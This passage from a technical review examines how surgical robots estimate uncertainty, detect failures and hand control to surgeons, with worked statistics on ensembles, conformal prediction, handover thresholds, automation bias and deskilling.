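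Maganti compared 30 dropout runs with six runs in which the software flipped or rotated the picture instead. The C-statistic for ranking wrongly labelled pixels as more uncertain than correct ones was 0.72 for dropout and 0.88 for the flips and rotations, which were also three times as fast. A retinal vessel looks much the same at any angle, so the result may not carry over to the abdomen, where position helps to identify a structure.

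Engineers can train an ensemble of several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then use the amount of disagreement between them as the uncertainty estimate. The networks tend to agree when the training data clearly determine the answer, and often disagree on unfamiliar images. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. The method fails when all the networks have learned the same wrong rule. For example, if the cystic duct was the left tube in every training case, five networks could all choose the left tube in a patient whose duct is on the right, and the uncertainty estimate would be low.

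Many surgical policies output a movement rather than a category, so disagreement between predictions is measured as a distance or an angle. Developers must then use past trials to determine how much disagreement is associated with failure.

### Five networks moving tissue

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, had a research version of the da Vinci robot estimate its own chance of failure. The robot had to grip a piece of tissue and move it into a given shape. A depth camera measured the tissue's surface, and the software compared the current shape with the goal and calculated how to move and turn the gripper. After each movement, the camera measured again, and the cycle repeated until the calculated movement was almost zero.

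The team trained five copies of the network on 11,566 simulated movements of a soft box, then used them on chicken and beef ex vivo without further training. The robot followed the average of the five copies' proposals. The team measured disagreement about position as the average squared distance of the proposals from their mean, and used a similar measure for rotation.

In 20 trials with good grip points and simple goals, the robot succeeded every time. In 15 trials with a poor grip point, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a fold that needed two kinds of movement in sequence, it succeeded once. A version with Monte Carlo dropout failed all ten of its trials, even though they were easy. Leaving dropout on had made the robot's movements worse, so the team continued with the ensemble alone.

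The researchers then examined 30 trials to see whether disagreement predicted failure. The raw amount of disagreement hardly did. They compared its values in successful and failed trials using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The divergence was 0.36 for position and 0.51 for rotation. The change in disagreement after the first movement was much more informative, with divergences of 3.1 for position and 4.1 for rotation. Disagreement tended to fall more at that point in trials that went on to succeed than in trials that failed, plausibly because a good first movement leaves a smaller and easier task, on which the networks converge.

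Thompson and colleagues used these 30 trials to set thresholds. If disagreement did not fall by a set amount after the first movement, the robot signalled for help and a person finished the task by remote control. They tested the thresholds in 40 further trials, half with chicken and half with beef. The robot alone would have failed in 21 of them. The table, recalculated from their counts, shows the results under each rule.

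| Signal that triggered a request | Requests for help | Requests that were needed | Trials the robot kept | Failures among kept trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 23 | 19 | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Rotation | 27 | 19 | 13 | 2 (15%) |
| Either | 29 | 20 | 11 | 1 (9%) |

The team reports that the position rule raised the success rate from 47.5% to 95% while allowing autonomous work in about 78.9% of trials. That second figure covers only the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help, of which it completed 15 alone. Over all 40 trials, the robot worked without handing over to a person in 17, a coverage of 42.5%, and succeeded in 15. A person completed the other 23 of the 38 successful trials, so the 95% success rate depends largely on human help. A robot that always asked for help would score 100% on the same measure if the person never failed.

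The rule did pick out dangerous trials. If the robot had kept 17 trials at random, about nine would have failed instead of two. But two failures in 17 are compatible with a true selective risk between about 1% and 36%. The observed rate of 12% might be acceptable for a tissue pull that the robot can repeat, but it is about nine times the 1.3% threshold for cutting the duct.

Selective risk also depends on how many hard cases the robot meets, and more than half of these trials were too hard for it. Suppose the rule detects failures equally well in 1,000 easier trials, of which 50 would fail. The robot would keep about 755 trials and fail in 5 of them, or 0.7%. It would ask for help about 245 times, and fewer than one in five of those requests would be necessary.

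The team also tried the unchanged thresholds on a two-armed task, in which a person steered one arm and the software the other. The position rule triggered a request for help in 7 of 10 trials, but help was needed in only one of those. The rotation rule triggered a single request, in the trial where help was needed. On the earlier task, the position rule had performed better, missing the same number of failures as the rotation rule but triggering fewer needless requests. One failure is too few to show that the rotation rule is reliable, but the reversal shows that a threshold may need resetting for each new task.

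The signal is also limited in surgery because the robot has to move before it can measure the change in disagreement. That first movement is harmless when the robot is pulling on tissue, but not when it is cutting.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way of setting such limits that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, describe the most common version, for a model that predicts a number:

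1. Train the model, and set aside some calibration cases that it has not trained on.
2. For each calibration case, calculate how far the prediction was from the truth.
3. Sort these errors. With 19 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.
4. For a new case, give a range that extends that far on either side of the prediction.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of the two largest, so the range contains the truth with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however bad the model is, because larger errors produce a wider range.

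The 90% is an average over repeated draws of calibration cases and new patients, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular patient or kind of patient. If 80% of gallbladders are clear and 20% are scarred, a range that is right for 97% of the clear ones and only 62% of the scarred ones is still right for 90% overall.

The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If engineers calibrate on planned operations and surgeons then use the system in emergencies, the new errors will tend to be larger than the old ones. A new error will no longer be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors, and the real coverage could be far below 90% without surgeons being able to tell from the range.

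Sangalli and colleagues applied the method to videos of operations on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. Their network uses 64 video frames to predict the direction and distance an instrument will move over the next eight frames, with an error in direction of 47°. They calibrated on six patients and tested on four, repeating this 20 times with different splits. When they aimed for a range that would contain the true direction 70% of the time, the range was 112° wide and contained it 69.8% of the time.

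A robot needs direction and distance to be right at the same time, but both predicted ranges contained the true values only 44% of the time. Corrections raised this joint coverage to between 65% and 70%, approximately the guaranteed level, but widened the direction range to 200° or more, which is too vague to steer by.

Even the guarantee may not hold for new patients. Sangalli and colleagues argue that their cases are exchangeable because they sampled the calibration data at random and predicted each sequence separately. But sequences from one patient resemble each other, so thousands of them from six patients provide little evidence about a seventh. Peer reviewers, whose comments the conference published with the abstract, objected that no surgeon had assessed the output and that the team had not compared the method with dropout or ensembles.

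### Detecting a failure as it begins

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm. Their software learns from successful demonstrations how the camera picture normally changes after a given command. While the robot works, the software scores how unusual the actual change is. The alarm threshold is the highest score in 19 successful calibration runs. If the runs are exchangeable, the next successful run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold and causing a false alarm. The method gives no such guarantee for missed failures, because the calibration runs include no failures.

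The team tested this on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. With a camera close to the instrument, the software detected 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, it detected only 46.2% of the failures. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures themselves, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue. With the close camera, the software detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally.

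One way to catch failures is to stop a robot when the predicted picture differs from the real one. Huang and colleagues tried the simplest version, which measures the distance between one predicted picture and the camera's picture. With the close camera, it detected only 19.7% of failures. A movement can go well in many slightly different ways, so comparing it with a single prediction may count harmless differences as errors. A score that measures how improbable the new picture is among all the normal ones worked better.

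The researchers also adapted Thompson's signal, using the change in disagreement among three networks, and it detected 32.2% of failures. The networks, tasks and method of setting the threshold all differed from Thompson's, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the missed failures show a weakness of relying on disagreement alone, because networks can keep agreeing about a movement when the image barely shows the tissue. When the researchers added simulated blood to the image, the signal detected 3 of 40 failures, while the image-based score detected all 40.

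With the close camera, the alarm came about one second after the failure began, on average. This may be quick enough to catch a slipping grip, but not a wrong cut.

### Confirming the critical view before the first clip

In gallbladder removal, the most important estimate is whether the surgeon has reached the critical view of safety. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) applies conformal calibration to this decision. It is a preprint, and all three authors list a medical technology company as an affiliation. The study used videos from a public competition organised by SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons. Each video covered the 90 seconds before the surgeon applied the first clip, and three experts judged whether it met the conditions for the critical view. The study's software either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to check again.

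Experts often disagreed. Of 495 training videos that failed by majority vote, 135 had received one approving vote out of three. Much of this uncertainty comes from the case or the standard, so more training data would not remove it.

Xiang and colleagues set the software to confirm at most 10% of inadequate views on average. In 300 test videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. They show mathematically why better recognition can raise this error rate. If the software learns to reject more of the clearly inadequate views, it can accept lower scores and still stay within the 10% limit, but the extra errors fall on the disputed videos. With the proportions in the training data, halving the errors on clear cases from 6% to 3% raises those on disputed cases from 21% to 29%. Across 11 versions of the software, more accurate ones tended to make more errors on disputed videos,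 though the uncertainty interval narrowly includes the possibility of no relationship.

The proposed solution is a stricter threshold that must meet the 10% limit, with 90% confidence, separately for several groups, including disputed videos. With this threshold, the software wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed views, but the true error rate for such views could still be as high as 15%. The software also confirmed only 10% of adequate views in time, down from 35%.

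Limiting the share of inadequate views that the software confirms also does not limit selective risk. The test set contained 238 inadequate views and 62 adequate ones. If the software confirms 10% of the inadequate views and 35% of the adequate ones, it makes about 24 wrong confirmations and 22 right ones. In the test, about half of all confirmations were wrong.

The test also shows how easily exchangeability fails. Adequate views made up 29% of the training videos but 21% of the test videos, although both sets came from the same competition. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this and other reasons, their system, as tested, has no exact guarantee.

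They also calculate the minimum number of calibration cases a guarantee requires. To be 90% confident that an error rate is below 10%, a developer needs 22 cases without an error. A limit of 1% requires 230. The same formula gives 176 cases for the 1.3% handover threshold. Applied to SRT-H's eight successes, it gives an upper limit of 25% on the failure rate.

### Withholding the least certain answers

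In *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a reject option, also called selective prediction, on 5,000 frames from 50 operations. Their software marks the centre of the surgical action, which could guide a camera. In 29% of the frames the action has no clear centre, and the software should mark no point.

The software gave a point for the 80% of frames with the highest scores and none for the rest. Of the points it gave, 42.4% were wrong, compared with the 51% that would have been wrong if it had given a point for every frame. A point counted as wrong if the frame had no clear centre or if the point was off by more than a tenth of the picture's diagonal.

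The main problem was the accuracy of the points, not their ranking. The system located the centre correctly in only 49 of every 100 frames, so even a perfect ranking would have left 39% of the accepted points wrong at 80% coverage. To reduce selective risk much further, the system would have to answer less often or locate the centre better.

An improved network located more points correctly than the original, but the gain disappeared when the software selected points by entropy, because it rejected more of the correct ones. Selecting them with a separate score, trained on the improved network's own successes and errors, preserved the gain. A developer who updates a surgical policy therefore has to recheck its uncertainty score.

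The 80% rule requires ranking all frames from an operation together, which a robot can't do until the operation is over. Xue and colleagues therefore also set a fixed threshold on some operations and applied it to others. Coverage averaged 79%, close to the target, but ranged from 25.5% to 100% in individual operations. A robot using a fixed threshold could therefore call for help very often during one operation and never during another.

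### Safe and dangerous zones

Image models for gallbladder surgery can also colour the picture to show where dissection is safe. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a narrative review, describes how Madani and colleagues built an early model of this kind. They took ten frames from each of 290 videos, and three surgeons marked a "Go" zone near the lower edge of the gallbladder and a "No-Go" zone deeper in, towards the main ducts. After a fourth surgeon reviewed the marks, the team trained a network to reproduce them.

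*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports the Go/No-Go model's F1 scores on new data. An F1 score is close to 1 only if a model marks most of a zone and little outside it. The score fell from 0.70 in the original data to 0.58 in new operations for the Go zone, and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the No-Go zone. The model found only 52% of the Go zone but labelled 92% of all pixels correctly, because most of the picture belongs to neither zone.

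Marking dangerous tissue as safe could injure the patient, whereas missing part of a safe zone slows the robot. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* lists a 2024 model by Protserov and colleagues that found 82% of the safe, or "Go", zone, but only 48% of the area it marked as Go was correct. If a robot treated the model's marking as permission to cut, about half of the permitted area would lie outside the zone that experts had approved.

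The zones also don't show which tube is which. Cosma and colleagues describe a comparison of 11 operations with bile duct injuries and 11 without. The surgeons who caused injuries worked outside the Go zone more often, but some of the harmful movements took place inside it.

Newer models have better reported results. One model from two hospitals reached F1 scores of 0.97 for safe regions and 0.92 for dangerous regions on videos outside its training set. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 73 videos to highlight the gallbladder surface that surgeons should follow and an "alert zone" around the main ducts. Cosma and colleagues report a randomized experiment with an alert-zone system in which people chose where to cut on recorded videos rather than operating on patients.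 The share of safe choices rose from 58% to 90%.

This research is weakest on difficult gallbladders. Many studies excluded them or included very few, so the models have been trained least on the cases where misidentification is most likely. Good results on familiar images are also weak evidence that a model will work on new ones. One network matched the outlines in a public dataset almost perfectly, but its developers had split the data at random by image instead of by operation, so images from the same operation could appear in both training and testing. The network missed large parts of the anatomy on images from a private collection.

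In one study, software ran during 40 planned gallbladder removals. It recognised 33 of 34 adequate critical views and rejected all six inadequate ones. With only six inadequate views, the true rate of wrongly accepting them could still be as high as about 32%, at 90% confidence.

Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and found no trial that had randomized patients or surgical teams to operations with or without AI assistance and compared clinical outcomes. No study showed a reduction in bile duct injuries. Such a trial would need about 31,000 patients to detect a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15% by the usual statistical standards.

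## Handing control to a surgeon

An estimate of risk protects the patient only if the robot stops at the right level of risk and the surgeon who takes over does better than the robot would have. Engineers can choose that level, but they have less control over how well the surgeon performs after what may have been half an hour of watching a screen.

### Coverage and selective risk

Moving the handover threshold changes coverage (the share of cases in which the robot acts) and selective risk (its failure rate in those cases). The table uses the 4,000 invented gallbladder operations from the previous section and Score A's figures after an engineer has corrected them. The last column counts 100 points for each wrong cut by the robot and 1.3 points for each handover (1 for the handover itself and 0.3 for the surgeon's risk of cutting the wrong tube).

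| Handover threshold | Cases in which the robot cuts | Coverage | Wrong cuts by the robot | Selective risk | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,000 | 100% | 80 | 2.0% | 8,000 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 75% | 27 | 0.9% | 4,000 |
| 1.3% | 2,000 | 50% | 7 | 0.35% | 3,300 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 25% | 2 | 0.2% | 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0 | – | 5,200 |

Each stricter threshold lowers both coverage and selective risk. Total loss is smallest at 1.3%, the threshold that the handover formula gives for these values. Lowering the threshold to 0.3% reduces selective risk further, but the surgeon then takes over another 1,000 operations. Those handovers add 1,300 points of loss and prevent five wrong cuts, which would have added 500 points in total. A hospital that looked only at selective risk would wrongly choose the 0.3% threshold.

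### Seven scores and one threshold

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared the effect of changing the uncertainty score with the effect of changing the threshold. The software recognised everyday activities from wearable cameras and sensors, the only robot was simulated, and the study did not involve surgery.

Most of the results come from 1,875 video clips showing seven kinds of activity. The software labelled 63.5% of the clips correctly. Each clip received seven uncertainty scores. Four summarised one network's softmax values in different ways, two came from 30 runs with Monte Carlo dropout, and one from an ensemble of three networks. When the thresholds were set to give equal coverage, each of the other six scores led to the same choice as softmax entropy, the standard score, in 97.8% to 99.5% of clips.

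Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than replacing one softmax score with another, which changed the software's accuracy by less than 0.5%. When the software acted only on the 10% of clips with the highest confidence scores, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%.

The software achieved that lower error rate by handing over most of the clips. It acted on about 188 and got 37 of them wrong. It deferred the other 1,687, although it would have labelled about 1,040 of those correctly.

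The seven scores may have agreed because they all start from the same kind of label probabilities. They were about equally mediocre at ranking errors, with C-statistics between 0.65 and 0.67. Scores that use different information can differ far more. With a camera close to the instrument, Huang and colleagues' image-based score detected about three times as many failures as disagreement between networks did. Engineers may therefore gain much more from measuring something else than from summarising the same output in a new way.

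How a system combines a model's answers can affect its accuracy. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a model five times what a person in a video would do next and merged the answers in three ways. The method with the worst calibration for the top answer was more accurate than the others when the system acted only on confident predictions.

An uncertainty score is of little use when the system is inaccurate. Gaus and colleagues trained their network on between 5% and 70% of the data to see when its uncertainty began to rank errors reliably. This happened at an accuracy of about 33% on one dataset, 58% on another and 70% on the third, so a developer can't assume that a threshold from one task applies to another. On the hardest dataset, where the network was right 46% of the time, deferring uncertain clips did not reduce the error rate in a test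 with half the video frames removed.

Gaus and colleagues report that, in the same test on the 1,875 clips, the error rate fell from 38.8% to 11.5% at a threshold meant to keep 80% of clips. This drop looks too large, because acting on 80% of the clips would have left an error rate of at least 23.5%, even with a perfect ranking. Either the software acted on far fewer clips or the figure measures something else, so the result is poor evidence that the method copes with damaged video.

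### Weighing errors against handovers

To choose the threshold, which they write as τ, Gaus and colleagues minimise an expected cost:

J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ))

C_err is the penalty for an error, and C_def is the penalty for deferring. Risk and Cov are the selective risk and coverage at that threshold. The first term is the average penalty from the system's errors, and the second is the average penalty from its handovers. The last column of the gallbladder table shows the result of the same calculation for 4,000 cases, with C_err at 100 and C_def at 1.3.

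Gaus and colleagues varied the ratio of C_err to C_def from 0.5 to 20. At low ratios, the best policy was to act on every clip. At a ratio of 20, the best threshold on their uncertainty scale fell from 1.0 to 0.236, so the software deferred much more often.

Their error rates also show the limits of adjusting a threshold. If an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a deferral, acting on only the most confident 10% of clips is better than acting on all of them. If it is more than about 5 times as bad, deferring every clip is better still, because one in five of those confident answers is wrong. In the gallbladder example, a wrong cut is about 77 times as bad as a handover, so this software should not act at all unless a stricter threshold can select clips with an error rate below 1.3%.

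As Gaus and colleagues acknowledge, the formula treats the cost of deferring as fixed and leaves out failures of the fallback. In their simulation, a robot had to go left, right or straight ahead through a narrow passage, and it waited safely whenever it deferred. As it acted on more cases, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. When the researchers replaced this safe fallback with driving straight on, collisions and total cost rose substantially, although the main uncertainty scores they compared still performed much alike. The simulation turned activity labels into directions by an arbitrary rule, so it tests how the costs of acting and deferring add up but does not measure how well a robot can steer.

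In surgery, the fallback is often a person who can make the same mistake. If the surgeon cut the wrong tube in 2% of the operations handed over, each handover would add 3 points to the total loss instead of 1.3. The best threshold in the table would then be 3%, with a total loss of 5,700 points. A hospital that kept the old threshold of 1.3% would lose 6,700.

### Unfamiliar cases

Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activities out of training to test whether the software's uncertainty could be used to detect new ones. The software was no less certain about the new activities. Its C-statistics for telling them from known ones were 0.35, 0.42 and 0.49 on the three datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. On the dataset with the lowest figure, the software gave its preferred label an average probability of 73.8% for new activities and 66.3% for known ones. The new activities probably shared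 movements and objects with familiar ones, so the network confidently assigned them to the nearest known label.

Detection on that dataset improved to 0.67 when the omitted activities were the rarest, which differed more from the others. But the dangerous cases in gallbladder surgery are those that look familiar, such as a main bile duct that resembles the cystic duct. With scores like these, a system with a stricter threshold would hand ordinary cases to the surgeon first and keep control of the unfamiliar ones.

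Gaus and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism for detecting new kinds of case, or a cautious fallback whenever such a case is likely. Yee and colleagues' check of the starting position before each rabbit operation was a simple version of such a mechanism. In the gallbladder experiments, people did this screening by choosing which tissues the robot would work on.

### When the robot may resume

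A handover can be temporary. *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that a robot can use to decide when to give up control and when to take it back. The measure extends the group's work with an ensemble of five networks for moving tissue.

The group's earlier measure of disagreement was the variance of the five proposed movements, V in the formula below. Agreement volatility is how sharply this variance would change if the tissue had a slightly different shape. For position it works like this:

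V(X) = (1/5) × Σ |tᵢ(X) − t̄(X)|²

volatility at point p = |∂V/∂p|

X is the set of surface points that the depth camera measures, tᵢ is the movement that network i proposes, and t̄ is the average proposal. The second line is the size of the gradient, which is how fast V changes as point p moves.

For example, suppose the variance is 4 mm² for two pieces of tissue, and shifting one surface point by a millimetre raises it to 4.1 mm² for the first piece and 9 mm² for the second. Judged by the original variance alone, the two are equally uncertain, but a small camera error or a slight movement of the tissue could make the networks disagree much more on the second piece.

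The robot repeats the following steps as it works:

1. The camera measures the tissue, and each network proposes a movement.
2. The software calculates the variance and volatility, for rotation as well as position.
3. A trained classifier uses these values to give control to the robot or to a person.
4. When the person has moved the tissue into a shape on which the networks agree steadily enough, the classifier returns control to the robot.

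In tests on a research version of the da Vinci, the new measure raised success rates and reduced reliance on human help by a modest 10% compared with a version that used variance alone. The software also calculates volatility separately for each surface point, so it can colour a map of the tissue to show where the uncertainty comes from. This may help a surgeon who takes over decide where to look first.

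Returning control to the robot also has risks. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* describes an experiment in which operators lined a robot up with a valve and the software took over to close it as soon as it detected the valve. This change could be a problem for the operators even though it was planned. In surgery, the instrument should not start moving by itself while a person is still correcting the position of a clip. A robot could wait for the surgeon to confirm, but this would lose some of the time that automatic resumption saves.

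The threshold for resuming should also be lower than the threshold for handing over. If both were 1.3%, control would pass back and forth as the estimate drifted between 1.2% and 1.4%, and five handovers would lose 5 points even if nobody made a mistake.

### Whether the surgeon is ready

In the handover formula, h is the surgeon's chance of failing. Published injury rates describe surgeons who dissected the tissue themselves and watched the ducts come into view. A surgeon who takes over from a robot has missed some of that work, so the true h may be higher than the published rates.

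Thompson and colleagues explain in their earlier paper that a handover can start in two ways. The person can watch and decide when to step in, which requires constant attention and a good sense of what the robot will do next. Or the robot can request help, which lets the person relax but makes the request more likely to surprise them.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover, but notes that evaluations of surgical automation rarely assess handovers. Much of the evidence on handovers therefore comes from other kinds of work, especially driving.

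In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) had 15 licensed drivers steer a simulated car from a da Vinci surgical console. While the car drove itself, the drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded and they had to take control. The car was then three seconds from a pedestrian, but in half the scenarios the pedestrian was safely on the pavement and the alarm was false. The paper cites earlier research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

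A surgical robot that stops before cutting a duct can usually hold still for 25 seconds without harm, but not if an artery is bleeding. The da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in position, so a robot could keep control of the instruments until the surgeon is looking. But the sensor can't detect whether the surgeon understands the picture yet.

Automation seems to make this understanding harder to recover. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simulated air traffic control task, people who had been using less automation were faster to resolve a conflict between aircraft that the software had missed. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes work by Kaber and Endsley in which people performed best with low to intermediate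 automation, and higher levels reduced their ability to recover when the automation failed. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* cites a meta-analysis that named this pattern ("the higher they are, the further they fall") the lumberjack effect.

A person may also miss the moment to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot as it navigated. Novices relied on obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall, while more experienced users gave it more time to solve the problem itself. Neither habit would help much when a robot is about to cut the main bile duct, because a smooth cut through the wrong duct looks like a successful one, and a surgeon who waits to see whether the robot corrects itself will be too late.

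Checking the machine's work is hard even when that is the person's only task. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describe their own experiments on registration, the step that lines up a robot's map with the patient's body. People judged from images how far the two were out of line. They did better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on.

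The rest of the team may not make up for a distracted surgeon. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, bedside staff can disengage when the surgeon controls more of the instruments and leaves them less to do. A surgeon could disengage for the same reason when a robot works by itself.

### Loss of practice

A surgeon's skill may also fade over months if a machine does much of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the software was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

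The study compared two periods without randomizing anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. It also concerns spotting growths, not handling instruments. Still, spotting a growth on a screen is more like identifying a duct than stitching, and the decline appeared within months.

Surgical robots could reduce surgeons' practice unevenly. At a threshold of 1.3%, the robot in the table handles all the clear and slightly inflamed gallbladders and leaves the inflamed and scarred ones to the surgeon. An experienced surgeon would do half as many operations, all of them difficult. A trainee would lose the easy cases that surgeons normally learn on.

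If lack of practice raised the surgeon's risk from 0.3% to 1.2%, the correct threshold would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%. The robot should then operate on the inflamed gallbladders as well, leaving the surgeon with even less practice. A hospital could break the cycle by having surgeons do some of the easy operations, even where the robot's estimated risk is slightly lower.

### Needless requests

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most handovers will look unnecessary to the surgeon. At a threshold of 1.3%, the robot in the table hands over 2,000 operations, and it would have cut the wrong tube in 73 of them. So in about 26 of every 27 handovers, the surgeon finds that the robot had the right tube. The handovers are still justified because a wrong cut is so harmful.

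Prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies that van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. Many of those decisions were reasonable, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But overriding may become a habit that extends to the alerts that do matter. Drivers can react similarly. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), one participant said that continuous beeping made people indifferent to the warning, though a single remark is weak evidence.

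A surgeon can't ignore a handover in quite the same way, because the robot has stopped and someone must do something. But a tired surgeon could glance at the picture and tell the robot to continue. The records would then show a completed safety check, although nobody had examined the duct again. A hospital could look for this by recording how long surgeons take before letting the robot continue and how often they change the plan.

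### Wrong advice and withheld advice

Before a robot hands control to a surgeon, it may already have displayed a prediction, for example by highlighting one tube as the probable cystic duct. Studies of diagnosis suggest that incorrect advice can mislead even experts.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not solve the problem.

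Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was right in 82.3% and 45.5% of cases, respectively.

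An obvious remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. This assumes that clinicians who know the model has abstained will decide as they would have without it. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour et al., 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and chose treatment for hospital patients described in written cases.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
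|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 56–75% |
| Inaccurate AI prediction | 56% | 46–66% |
| Notice that the AI had abstained | 64% | 54–73% |

Abstaining removed most of the harm done by the wrong predictions, though the intervals overlap, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. But the clinicians' mistakes changed. When they knew that the model had abstained, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. Perhaps some took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it".

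These clinicians read descriptions at their own pace, whereas a surgeon would have a patient on the table and an instrument next to the duct. The effect could be stronger, weaker or reversed in surgery. A surgeon might take a handover as a warning that the anatomy is dangerous, or assume that the arm has reached the end of its range. To estimate h properly, researchers would have to measure it after a real handover, with whatever message the robot displays.

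### Displays and earlier warnings

Designers reply that these are faults of particular interfaces, and that better ones can prepare the surgeon. Some evidence for this comes from a driving experiment, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse afterwards. An earlier warning therefore seems to improve how people use control, even if they take longer to accept it.

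Earlier warnings depend on earlier signs of trouble, which are less reliable. Huang and colleagues' alarm sounded about a second after a failure had begun, so it gave no advance warning. Software predicting the same failures ten seconds ahead would probably miss more of them or raise more false alarms.

Displays and shared control have helped in some surgical tasks. Cho and colleagues describe a system for drilling screw holes in the spine that combines images overlaid on the surgeon's view, resistance felt through the controls and a model of where the surgeon is looking. It did better than either the surgeon or the robot alone. The STAR robot's confidence-based sharing of control also reduced its operator's working time compared with manual control. But displays weren't enough in the registration experiments, where people given several kinds of picture still couldn't verify the alignment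 reliably.

Another approach is to keep the surgeon operating and let the robot assist. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, a da Vinci robot handled suction by itself whenever sensors suggested the user was under high mental load. Users finished a stitching exercise 162 seconds faster than when they controlled the suction themselves. The experiment did not test emergencies, but a surgeon who is already stitching knows what is happening in the wound.

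The most dangerous moments in gallbladder removal are also predictable, so the handover can be planned. The robot could stop at the critical view in every operation while the surgeon examines the two structures from the console. This would suit the patients interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, who all expected their surgeon to be physically present even if a robot did the work. A surgeon already at the console can also take over almost immediately. This arrangement suits a stricter threshold of 0.4%, at which the robot in the table would cut the duct in only a quarter of the operations.

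## Whether a system can be both cautious and useful

A robot that hands every operation over to the surgeon causes no injuries itself, but it also does no useful work. In the table of 4,000 invented gallbladder operations, such a robot lost 5,200 points through handovers and the surgeon's own errors, compared with 3,300 at the best threshold. For the same reason, Yee and colleagues could not choose a design for their appendix robot by picking the one with the fewest safety violations, because "a policy that does nothing never violates the trocar", the tube through which an instrument enters the abdomen.

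Control engineers call caution "safety" and usefulness "liveness". *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) equates safety with staying inside a set of acceptable states and liveness with settling at the goal, and argues that control theorists have studied safety much less than liveness.

### The argument that caution costs usefulness

The argument has four premises:

1. The system has some chance of failing whenever it acts, and none when it hands over.
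2. A more cautious system acts in fewer cases.
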